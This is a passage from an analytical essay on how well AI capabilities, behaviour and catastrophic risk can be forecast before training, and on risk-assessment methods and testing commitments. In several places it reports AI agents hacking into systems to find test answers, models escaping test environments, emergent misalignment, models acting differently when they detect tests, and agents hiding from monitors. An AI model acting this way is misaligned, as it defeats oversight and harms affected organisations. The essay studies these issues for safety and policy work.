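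Forecasts of what AI will achieve by a given date do worse, because the forecaster must also guess what developers will do. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of AI progress published in April 2025, made many checkable predictions. One was that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), a review of their own forecasts, reports that the score reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. Respondents to a separate survey expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the result was 81%.

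Those forecasts were too high, but no simple correction would make the next ones accurate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but an index built from one coding benchmark showed no acceleration. That benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training may not have focused on those conditions.

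Scores on a hard new test can also rise very fast. In January 2025, when Phan and colleagues released Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, the best model scored 8% on the full set. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. A regulator who took the early score to mean that expert-level answers were far off would have had less than two years to change course.

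### Do abilities arrive suddenly?

If abilities can appear without warning, small test runs may not reveal them before the full training run. Researchers have argued about this since 2022. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that loss falls smoothly as models grow, while particular skills can improve suddenly. In one of their examples, a version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got less than 10% of three-digit additions right, while the version with 175 billion got about 80%.

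Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases later that year in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The idea spread quickly, and it posed a problem for anyone trying to regulate AI based on forecasts.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come from the choice of metric. If the right answer to a sum is 1,357, a model that answers 1,356 gets no marks for an exact match, the same as a model whose answer is completely wrong. When they scored arithmetic by how much of each answer was wrong, the sudden jump became a steady improvement. They also found that over 92% of the supposed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests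 appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

They were largely right about the measurements, but real tasks often give no partial credit either. Consider a break-in that takes 100 equally hard steps, where one mistake ends the attempt. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes the whole task about 0.6% of the time (0.95 to the power of 100). At 99% per step, it completes about 37% of attempts, and at 99.9%, about 90%. The model can therefore go from harmless to dangerous while its success rate per step improves only gradually.

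The same arithmetic magnifies errors in a forecast. If a developer predicts 99.5% per step but could be off by up to 0.4 percentage points in either direction, the true chance of completing the task lies between about 41% and 90%. These figures are only an illustration, because real agents can notice a mistake and try again. Retrying also helps a model finish, so it could make the jump happen earlier.

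Developers could forecast better by measuring the gradual improvement that test scores can hide. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a way to do this when small models score zero on a test. Researchers give the models hints of varying strength, so that even weak ones get some answers right, and fit a single formula relating accuracy to computing power and hint strength. They then set the hint strength to zero to predict how larger models will do without help. This is progress on the problem that Wei and colleagues described. But researchers need a test with known answers to supply hints, so the method can't predict an ability that nobody has thought to look for.

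### Dangerous abilities

Even with a reliable forecast of loss, a developer would not know the loss at which a model becomes a competent hacker. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. This claim is strong and hard to check, but the published scaling laws do not contradict it, because they predict loss and not the abilities a model will have at that loss.

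Forecasters therefore often use a broader measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Most of these tasks involve software, so the measure has some relevance to hacking and automated AI research. METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's later update, reports a doubling time of about three and a half months for newer models. That raises annual growth from 3.3-fold to tenfold, so a forecast based on the old rate would have been too low by a factor of three after one year and about nine after two.

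The trend is still more reliable than the individual measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with a measured horizon of ten hours might therefore have a true horizon anywhere from about four to 23 hours, and its developer could not be sure whether it had crossed a capability threshold set at eight hours.

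The best public record of forecasts about a dangerous ability covers the automation of AI research, which the EU's Code of Practice counts as a source of systemic risk. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, revises its dates every few months and explains why. When the scenario came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for the major breakthroughs, though their median dates were somewhat later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that figure to about 75%.

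The forecast dates then began to move closer. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median date had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported little change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said that better evidence had made them somewhat more confident.

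METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, in August, even the most aggressive of their forecasts had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They all now expect AI that outperforms a company's best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

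The group deserves credit for publishing its forecasts, grading them and saying when it was wrong, which few others do, and its original scenario now looks closer to the truth than its later, more cautious dates. METR's estimate of the total speed-up is also rough, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times, and a figure near the bottom of that range would be much less surprising. But these specialists work full-time on one question, and new evidence still moved their dates by a year or more within months, so a company filling in a risk assessment before a training run is unlikely to do better.

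### Behaviour

A model's abilities depend heavily on how much training it gets, but its behavior can also depend on small details of the training data. Betley and colleagues showed this by accident in 2025, when they fine-tuned well-behaved models on about 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying code with security flaws. They expected the models to write bad code. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models also became toxic and behaved badly in response to general prompts unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model made for coding.

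The researchers ran two comparisons to find the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not misbehave, which suggests that fine-tuning on code was not to blame. Models trained on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational did not misbehave either, so the cause seems to have been the apparent purpose of the answers. Giving someone flawed code without warning looks like something a malicious assistant would do, and the models may have generalised from that.

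Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked other researchers to rate how surprising they would find each result on a list that mixed real results with invented ones. The researchers rated the real results as very surprising. This was close to a direct test of whether experts can forecast the effect of a change in training, and they could not. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes an explanation after the fact, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the safety training a model has already had. If this is right, developers have reason to distrust any late change to a model, but they still can't calculate how much harm a particular dataset will do.

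Behavior is also harder to measure than loss. Scaling laws work because software measures a small model's loss directly, whereas a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), in METR's *Notes*, had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 tests of capability. Recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap. A curve fitted to results from such tests may therefore predict how future models will behave in tests rather than in ordinary use.

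Researchers have foreseen some kinds of bad behaviour in general terms. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) warned that systems trained to earn rewards would find ways to collect them without doing the job. The agents that broke into Hugging Face to look for test answers fit that description fairly well. Developers can use such warnings to decide what to look for, but not to estimate how likely a particular training run is to produce a model that cheats, or how far the model will go. To find that out, they have to test the trained model, as OpenAI did before shelving the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

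### Effects in the world

Even if developers knew a model's scores and habits, its effects could still surprise them, because those also depend on how people use it. Benchmarks are unreliable even as a guide to ordinary usefulness. METR's *Notes* report that maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the recent AI-written code changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

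The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to measuring practical effects because it tests AI agents on real freelance projects. Graders decide whether a client would accept the work as at least equal to a professional's. At first, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for its earlier model Claude Opus 5.5. A policymaker who had assumed from the first results that freelancers had years to adjust would have been wrong within about a year.

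Revenue has been easier to forecast, at least for some. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, close to the $18 billion that *AI 2027* predicted. In the survey that overestimated SWE-bench scores, however, forecasters underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. If they had based their revenue forecast on their forecast of capabilities, correcting the capabilities forecast would have lowered the revenue forecast further and made it less accurate.

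Revenue is also relatively easy to predict because it adds up the decisions of millions of customers, and their individual differences tend to cancel out. A catastrophe is harder to predict because it may depend on a single person with a grudge, one unpatched server or an on-call engineer who dismisses an alarm. Too few similar disasters have happened to estimate a rate, and an accurate sales forecast doesn't provide one.

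### How much warning a forecast gives

The table gives rough error figures for each kind of forecast. The figures come from different studies and measure different things, so they are more useful for comparing orders of magnitude than for strict ranking.

| What to predict | How far ahead | Typical error | What upsets the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | The next run, from runs with a hundredth of its computing power or less | Below 1% in the best tests | New data or methods; OpenAI's yearly trend steepened about sevenfold |
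| Benchmark scores | A larger model of a known type, or several months of progress | 2–4% on average for a model; 7–10 points for a date | Reinforcement learning, hard tests, all-or-nothing scoring |
| Dangerous abilities | Months, where a good test exists | A factor of two or three in level; a year or more in timing | Long tasks, abilities that nobody has tested for |
| Behaviour | Only the general kind of failure | No dependable figure | Small changes in training data; models that recognise tests |
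| Effects in the world | About a year for revenue | From about 10% to a factor of two; no dependable figure for rare disasters | What users, attackers and defenders decide to do |

Loss is the easiest outcome to predict, but it is not itself a harm, which is a problem for a risk-based rule. In a risk analysis done before training, a developer could give a precise figure for loss, a usable range for many test scores and a wide range for known dangerous abilities. For behaviour and rare disasters, it could describe what might go wrong, but any probability it gave would be mostly guesswork.

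The good forecasts also depend on a developer's small runs and knowledge of its own methods. OpenAI's loss had been falling faster for about nine months before the public saw the figures. A regulator that wants to use such a forecast would need it from the developer before the main run begins, along with the range in which the loss should fall. A loss outside that range would be a reason to investigate before training continues, though it would not be enough to tell what the model can do.

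## Can risk be assessed when the possible outcomes cannot all be listed?

Any probability given for a rare AI disaster is mostly guesswork, so some critics conclude that a risk-based approach to AI has no basis. They object to different steps of a risk assessment, and some of their objections are much easier to answer than others.

### Probabilities without past data

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, ask how anyone could justify a probability for the most extreme harm, human extinction caused by AI. They find only three ways and think all three fail.

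One way to estimate a risk is to count similar events in the past. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, and its estimate might shift by 20% depending on which drivers it counts. Extinction by AI has no comparable record. People have tried using animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution instead, but these provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

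Another method is to calculate the risk from a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how much rarer impacts become as asteroids get larger. They can therefore estimate how often an asteroid large enough to ruin the world's agriculture will hit, although nobody has seen such an impact. No theory of this kind covers the behaviour of AI companies and governments.

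The remaining option is to rely on judgement, but informed judgements of AI risk can differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, who have training and good records in forecasting, tried to persuade each other. The experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures very close to zero. Few people changed their minds, even though the organisers offered money for persuading others.

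Track records can't settle who is right about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Under a common scoring rule that uses logarithms, it would take about 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing that the first is better. If the second forecaster's minimum is ε, only a fraction ε of events have true probabilities below it, and the better forecaster gains about ε on each of those, so her average lead is about ε². Random variation in the average score shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts, so detecting that lead takes roughly 1/ε⁴ forecasts. Under another popular rule, which squares the errors, it would take about a trillion forecasts.

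This is a strong case against extinction forecasts, but a rule for AI development also has to cover more ordinary disasters, some of which have precedents. By the autumn of 2026, several developers had disclosed that models under test had got into other organisations' computers. A handful of cases is thin evidence, but an insurer could still use it to estimate the risk.

Some decisions also don't need a precise probability. Suppose that properly isolating a test environment costs $10 million and could prevent a break-in that would do $10 billion of damage. The isolation pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the break-in by more than 0.1 percentage points, whether that chance started at 2% or 20%. This method fails when plausible estimates of the reduction in risk fall on both sides of the break-even point, as they do for drastic measures against extinction.

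Refusing to give numbers doesn't avoid the problem either. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, and they think such restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. That is also a claim about a probability nobody can measure. They reply that people who want to limit others' freedom carry the burden of proof. This is a reasonable political principle, but it only settles who must produce the evidence. It would leave a government with no answer if the risk were high.

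### Harms that nobody can know beforehand

Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, objects to risk management itself. She argues that it was developed for software that engineers specify exactly, and that it aims to constrain systems and make them ever more precise. Generative models instead adapt continuously and produce endlessly varied outputs, and people use them within human systems that nobody fully understands either. In her view, risk management depends on knowledge of outcomes that nobody has, so it cannot prevent the unexpected ones. Howell thinks some harm is inevitable while society learns, and would rather prepare for its consequences through insurance and rules for particular uses.

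Her premise would be hard to dispute if every safeguard were aimed at a particular harm, but many are not. A fire door, for example, works however the fire started.

*AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, by Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, uses a division of risk from disaster planning into hazard (the earthquake), exposure (the people and buildings in the area) and vulnerability (how easily shaking damages those buildings). A city can't stop an earthquake, but it can reduce exposure by keeping people off the fault line and vulnerability by reinforcing its schools. Similarly, a developer that cuts every route from a test environment to the internet reduces the outside world's exposure to whatever the agents inside may try, including things nobody has thought of.

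Zanotti and her co-authors are more pessimistic. They argue that for general-purpose systems all three components are hard to estimate, because nobody knows what people will use the systems for or who will be affected. A developer can still reduce exposure without measuring it first, but without an estimate, the developer can't tell how much protection is enough.

Insurance has the same difficulty. To set a premium, an insurer needs some idea of how often losses will occur and how large they will be. It can protect itself by capping payouts or excluding catastrophes, but then the victims of the most unexpected harms go without compensation. Howell's proposal removes only some of the guesswork and moves much of it to the insurer.

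### An incomplete list

Carpenter and colleagues start from a list of what could go wrong. A simple example with invented numbers can illustrate the problem with an incomplete list.

Suppose an assessment lists one kind of disaster, with a 1% chance of happening each year and a cost of $10 billion. The expected loss is $100 million a year. Suppose there is also a disaster nobody has thought of, with a 0.1% chance each year and a cost of $1 trillion. Its expected loss is $1 billion a year, so the assessment counts about 9% of the true total of $1.1 billion. Studying the listed disaster more carefully would hardly help, because even if its real chance were 2%, the correction would add only $100 million a year.

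There is some reason to expect the worst losses to be missing from the list. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, points out that complex systems tend to produce many tiny events and a few enormous ones. If human height followed this pattern, most people would be very short and a few would be a hundred feet tall. Someone who had measured a thousand people might never have seen one of the giants. Carpenter and colleagues add that people tend to treat the worst thing that has happened so far as the worst that can happen. They call this the Lucretius problem, a name they take from the writer Nassim Taleb.

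An incomplete list of outcomes also creates a mathematical problem. Probabilities have to add up to 100% across a set of separate outcomes that someone can describe. An analyst can fix the sum by adding a category called "anything else", but nobody can say how much damage the outcomes in that category would do.

The best reply is that every field began with an incomplete list of possible outcomes, and that such lists improve. Carpenter and colleagues themselves say that medicine took more than a century to build the vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that now make it possible to count the side effects of drugs.

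Statisticians can estimate how incomplete a list of outcomes is. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, divides the number of kinds of event seen exactly once by the total number of events. If a regulator had reports of 50 incidents, and ten kinds of incident had each occurred only once, the chance that the next incident would be of a new kind would be about 10 in 50, or 20%. The method assumes that incidents keep arising in the same way, which might not hold after a more capable model is released, and it does not estimate how bad the new kind would be. It still gives regulators a good reason to collect reports of minor incidents, because disasters alone would provide too few events for the method to be useful.

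### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Even a complete list would not make very small probabilities trustworthy. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this argument in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), about scientific experiments that might have a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe. A calculated risk holds only if the theory, the model and the arithmetic behind it are all sound. The full probability has to allow for the case in which they are not:

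P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X means that the disaster happens, and A means that the argument for the estimate is sound. P(X | A) is the risk the scientists calculated, and P(X | not A) is the risk if their argument is flawed.

Suppose the calculated risk of disaster is one in a billion. Suppose also that arguments of this type are flawed one time in 1,000, and that if this one is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The chance that the argument is flawed and disaster follows is then one in a million. This accounts for almost all of the full risk, which is about a thousand times the calculated figure.

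American weapons designers made such a mistake in 1954. They expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to explode with a force of about 6 megatons because they assumed that one form of lithium in its fuel would contribute almost nothing. That lithium did contribute, and the force was 15 megatons.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept this reasoning but conclude from it that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, so the corrected figure rests on a guess. Guessing that the chance of disaster given a flawed argument is one in a million, instead of one in 1,000, would lower the full risk 500-fold, to about two in a billion.

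The formula is therefore useful for discounting risk estimates, though it is a poor way to produce them. If a developer reports a one-in-a-billion risk from a single line of reasoning, the estimate is weak evidence that the risk is that low, because the reasoning may be flawed. A second line of reasoning helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the full risk in the example above falls to about two in a billion. Two teams' estimates would not be independent if both relied on the same benchmark.

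Few people now claim that the risk from frontier AI is anywhere near as low as one in a billion. When an estimate is a few percent, a flaw in the argument behind it could as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher, so the formula gives no general reason for alarm.

### Harms that resist measurement

Kaminski's main complaint is that the word "risk" comes with assumptions. Unlike a danger, a risk is something people take, usually to gain something. Regulators who use the term tend to assume that the technology will go ahead and that their job is to fix it. In AI development, they would ask how to make a training run safer, but never whether it should take place.

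She also argues that risk assessments tend to leave out whatever cannot be quantified. For example, the American nuclear regulator refused to consider terrorist attacks because it could not quantify them. When regulators do have numbers, those numbers may conceal a choice. To judge chemicals in food, American officials took doses from animal studies and applied a safety factor of 100 for humans, a figure based more on intuition than on science. A layperson who wanted a different balance between cost and safety would have had trouble seeing that the figure was open to dispute.

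Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, draws on the legal scholar Julia Black to make the same point. Some harms have no common scale, so a regulator who must choose between losing species and leaving people poor cannot simply compare scores. Even where a scale exists, people use it differently. France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK all applied the same European food safety rules, which called for risk-based inspections, but they scored the risks so differently that they reached different results. Fry argues that the AI Act's tiers have a similar weakness, because calling something "high-risk" implies a probability, and legislators never showed how they had worked it out.

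Kaminski herself best answers the charge that risk regulation always lets a technology go ahead. Broadly defined, risk regulation includes some of the strictest regimes in American law. Drug companies may not sell a new medicine, and power companies may not run a reactor, until a regulator judges it safe enough. The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise to continue development only if they judge the risk acceptable, so a decision to stop is at least possible.

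Her point about measurement is stronger. Drug regulators can be strict because clinical trials give them something to measure. And when a developer decides that a risk is "acceptable", it makes the kind of value judgement that Kaminski and Fry worry about, and it has a financial interest in the decision. Legislators could improve on this by deciding openly which harms count and how much of each is too much. Assessors could then describe in words the harms that can't be measured. Kaminski notes that some risk regulation already works this way, so regulators don't have to leave such harms out.

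### Inventing disasters and pricing them

Carpenter and colleagues propose a way to add possible outcomes to the list and quantify them. They base it on an exercise in the American terrorism insurance programme, in which the government describes an attack that has never happened and insurers must estimate what it would cost them. One scenario was a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and it specified the weight of explosive and the direction of the wind.

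For AI, the cycle would run as follows.

1. An agency, which could be public or private, writes a detailed story of an AI disaster. One of the examples in the paper is a terrorist who uses a molecule-designing model to make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely the event is and how much damage it would do.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters also watch for real incidents and update their figures for those.
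4. The agency combines the two sets of estimates, publishes the result with the story, and starts on a new one.

The mathematics comes from insurance. Total losses up to time t are the sum of the losses from each disaster so far:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

If disasters occur at an average rate of λ a year and each causes an average loss of ξ, the expected annual loss is λ × ξ. An analyst who relies on history estimates λ by dividing the number of past disasters by the number of years, and so assigns a rate of zero to any kind of disaster that has never happened.

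The authors therefore divide all disasters into those that people have observed, those that people have only imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Their estimator adds up the first two groups:

Estimated loss = λ(observed) × ξ(observed) + λ(imagined) × ξ(imagined)

Each story moves one disaster from the unknown group into the imagined one. Suppose the $10 billion disaster in the earlier example has happened before. An estimate based on history alone would be $100 million a year. If a writer then thinks of the trillion-dollar disaster and the underwriters correctly estimate its chance at 0.1% a year, the estimate rises to $1.1 billion. If an analyst who doesn't take part has a 20% chance of thinking of that disaster herself, her estimate will average $300 million, which is $800 million too low.

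The cleverest part of the design is the separation of writers from underwriters. The writers can make their stories as lurid as they like because the underwriters decide whether the stories are plausible. This works only if the underwriters are calm. Carpenter and colleagues show that if the underwriters share the writers' fears, a single inflated estimate can push the total over a "red line" at which a regulator would halt the technology. The risk is especially high in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute the inflated one.

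Detailed, step-by-step stories are also useful for finding points at which someone could have intervened. In the subway example, a developer could have noticed the terrorist's questions to the model, and the police could have checked laboratories for the ingredients. A safety team can act on these points even if it ignores the underwriters' figures.

Nobody has tested whether the figures are accurate, and the mathematics can't show that they are. The proofs establish how far a non-participant's estimate falls short of the process's estimate, which may itself be wrong. The authors allow for errors by underwriters but assume that these average out to zero. If all underwriters undervalue the same unfamiliar kind of disaster, more rounds will only make them more confident. The authors admit that the estimates can't be checked against reality until a catastrophe happens, and say that the best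 way to find out whether the process is useful is to try it.

They also acknowledge several complications. The risk model treats disasters as independent, but one newly discovered software flaw can set off a series of attacks. Publishing the stories could give terrorists ideas. An AI model that was evading oversight might even favour harms they had not written about, which is an argument for keeping some stories secret. A team that has spent a year imagining disasters may also come to believe it has thought of everything.

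### Multiplying along a chain

Probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for nuclear plants and spacecraft, breaks a disaster into steps and estimates the probability of each. A rare accident may have no history, but there are often data on the failures that lead to it, such as how often a pump fails.

A model that breaks out of a test could serve as an example, again with invented figures. The agents try to leave in 10% of test series. When they try, they find a gap in the barriers 20% of the time. Monitoring fails to stop them in 30% of those cases, and 5% of the resulting escapes do serious damage. Multiplying the four figures gives a 0.0003 chance of serious damage per test series, or three in 10,000.

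The result is sensitive to errors in the figures. If every figure should have been twice as high, the result is 16 times larger, about one in 200. The steps may also be connected. If the skill that gets agents through the barrier also lets them hide from the monitor, monitoring may fail almost every time, which would raise the result to one in 1,000 even if the other figures are right.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, sets out a version of the method for general-purpose AI systems. Assessors work through the aspects of a system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use. They trace paths from these aspects to harms in society, and from harms back to possible causes. They rate the likelihood and severity of each path in bands rather than single figures, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each rating.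 A workbook then combines the results into a report card. Ziosi and colleagues count this among the few attempts to bring the methods of high-hazard industries to frontier AI.

The systematic search is valuable even before training, because it can find paths to harm that nobody would have thought of in a meeting. The likelihoods assigned to those paths are less reliable, because they depend on the model's capabilities, which can only be forecast before training. Such estimates also have no track record for AI yet.

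In 1975 the American *Reactor Safety Study* estimated that a nuclear reactor had about a one in 20,000 chance of a core meltdown each year. By the end of 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years and five had melted down, or about one meltdown per 2,900 reactor-years. The comparison is rough, because the study looked at two American plants and three of the five meltdowns followed a single tsunami. The study was more successful at ranking dangers. It drew attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes, which earlier safety work had neglected, and a combination of the two led to the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

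### Asking experts

When a step in the chain has no failure data, assessors ask experts. Careful assessors question each expert separately before the experts hear each other's views, ask for a range as well as a best guess, and require reasons. One long-established method, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, also includes questions whose answers the organisers already know. Experts who do well on those get more weight on the rest.

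Cooke's method needs test questions that resemble the real question. An engineer who knows how often valves stick can probably say something useful about a new valve. It is much less clear which questions would identify someone good at estimating the chance that an AI system will help to start an epidemic.

For long-range questions, the 2022 tournament tried to get around this by paying forecasters for predicting each other's answers. In tests on the effects of Covid-19 policies, this method had worked as well as scoring forecasters against real results. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works when there is little evidence, because forecasters can then predict the group most easily by copying the last published median.

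The tournament's short-range questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 review, superforecasters had given about a 2% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts about 9%. It happened in July of that year. This counts against the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who said that if anyone's figures for extinction deserved attention, it was the superforecasters'. It doesn't vindicate the experts' extinction figures either, because a better forecast about mathematics is only weak evidence that their forecasts about catastrophe are better.

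| Method | What it needs | What it produces | Have the results been checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined disasters and underwriters | Detailed new stories; underwriters who judge independently of the writers | An expected yearly loss, without the disasters nobody imagined | No |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | The paths to each harm and a likelihood for every step | Bands of likelihood and severity | In nuclear power, where meltdowns proved more frequent than the first estimate; not for AI |
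| Expert elicitation | Relevant expertise and, ideally, similar questions with known answers | Probabilities, often with a wide spread | On short-range questions, where forecasters underestimated AI |

### Which problems can more work solve?

A sceptic can fairly say that none of these methods has produced a reliable probability of an AI catastrophe. How much this matters for regulation depends on whether this failure is permanent. Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems in frontier AI risk management by cause: scientists disagree, AI practice clashes with established risk management, or firms are not doing what everyone agrees they should.

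Much of the difficulty in listing outcomes comes from work that hasn't been done. Researchers have published many catalogues of harms and methods for thinking like an attacker, yet Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations still don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Developers are also inconsistent about publishing model cards, short documents that state a model's intended uses and limitations. A regulator could require both misuse lists and model cards now. Neither would produce a complete list of harms, but a firm that hasn't written down the harms it can think of can't reasonably blame deep ambiguity for the gaps.

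Estimating likelihood is a scientific problem, and methods for anticipating misuse are immature, partly because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect. Better incident records and tests should narrow some estimates, but they may never narrow them enough for the rarest disasters. Ziosi and colleagues accept that some of the problems they list need constant management because nobody will fully solve them. They also warn that a topic may have few known problems because researchers understand it too poorly to identify them. Their catalogue can therefore leave out problems that nobody has identified yet, as can any list of possible disasters.

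The conflict with established practice is harder to resolve through effort alone. Safety standards start from a product's intended use and end with a probability of harm, but a general-purpose model in training has no specific intended use, and its probability of harm can't be estimated. Most developers use capability thresholds instead. Whether these can replace a limit on risk depends on how early and how reliably tests can detect that a model has crossed one.

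## Can repeated testing during development replace prediction?

The main defence of a risk-based approach to AI development is that developers don't need to forecast what a model will be able to do if they test it often during training and have already agreed how to respond at each level of ability. Similarly, a doctor who can't predict whether a patient's blood pressure will rise can measure it every month and decide beforehand which reading calls for treatment.

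In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues accepted that dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly. They wanted developers to repeat risk assessments when important new information appears, and to avoid large jumps in ability between generations of models. Smaller jumps help because a test can detect that a model has passed a threshold only after it has done so, and a model won't be far past the threshold if the increase in ability was small.

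The agreed response is an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated protective step if tests find a stated capability. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim was to make companies build safeguards sooner. A company has a strong reason to do so if it has stated in its own policy that training a model with a certain ability is unsafe until those safeguards are ready.

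### From a threat to a response

A developer that works this way has six decisions to make.

1. Name a threat. For example, someone with an undergraduate science degree might use a model to make a biological weapon.
2. Set a capability threshold. In this case, it could be the ability to give such a person significant help.
3. Choose a test. The real task is too dangerous to try, so testers use substitutes, such as asking novices to carry out a harmless laboratory procedure with and without the model.
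4. Leave a safety margin. The alarm should go off below the threshold, because tests are imprecise and the model will keep improving until the next one.
5. Set the interval between tests, in months or in amount of training.
6. Fix the response, such as tighter security, filters on dangerous requests or a halt to training.

None of this requires estimating the probability of disaster, which is the weakest part of a risk analysis. But it still requires some prediction. Someone has to think of a threat before anyone can test for it, so the method offers little protection against harms nobody has imagined. Developers also have to forecast how fast the ability will grow before the next test in order to set the margin and the interval. That forecast is much easier than most because it covers one measured quantity over a few months.

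### How often is often enough?

Suppose a model has reached 60% of a threshold and its ability doubles every four months. To reach the threshold, it has to improve by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, which takes 4 × log₂(1.67), or about three months. A developer that tests every six months would discover that the model had crossed the threshold about three months late. If progress were twice as fast, the model would cross in about six weeks.

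If tests are T months apart and ability doubles every d months, a model will stay below the threshold until the next test only if its ability is now below 2^(−T/d) times the threshold. The alarm should therefore be set at that level.

| Ability doubles every | Alarm level if tests are monthly | Every 3 months | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 92% | 77% | 59% |
| 4 months | 84% | 59% | 35% |
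| 2 months | 71% | 35% | 13% |

These figures assume perfect measurement, but measured time horizons, for example, may be off by a factor of 2.3. With a four-month doubling time and tests every six months, an error that large lowers the alarm level from 35% to about 15%. If the safeguards then take three months to build, it falls to about 9%. An alarm set that low would go off for many harmless models, and staff might learn to ignore it.

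Anthropic has moved towards longer testing intervals and looser margins. Its first policy, in 2023, called for tests every three months and a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give a warning well before a model reached a dangerous scale. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the shorter interval had led to rushed tests, and the company could not make confident predictions about the buffer with its techniques.

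This was a defensible choice in 2024, since a hurried test may well be worse than a late one. Anthropic thought the risk was small because abilities were improving fairly smoothly, and added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. They probably are necessary now, because progress at the company is about twice its historical rate.

### What the companies promise before release

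In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

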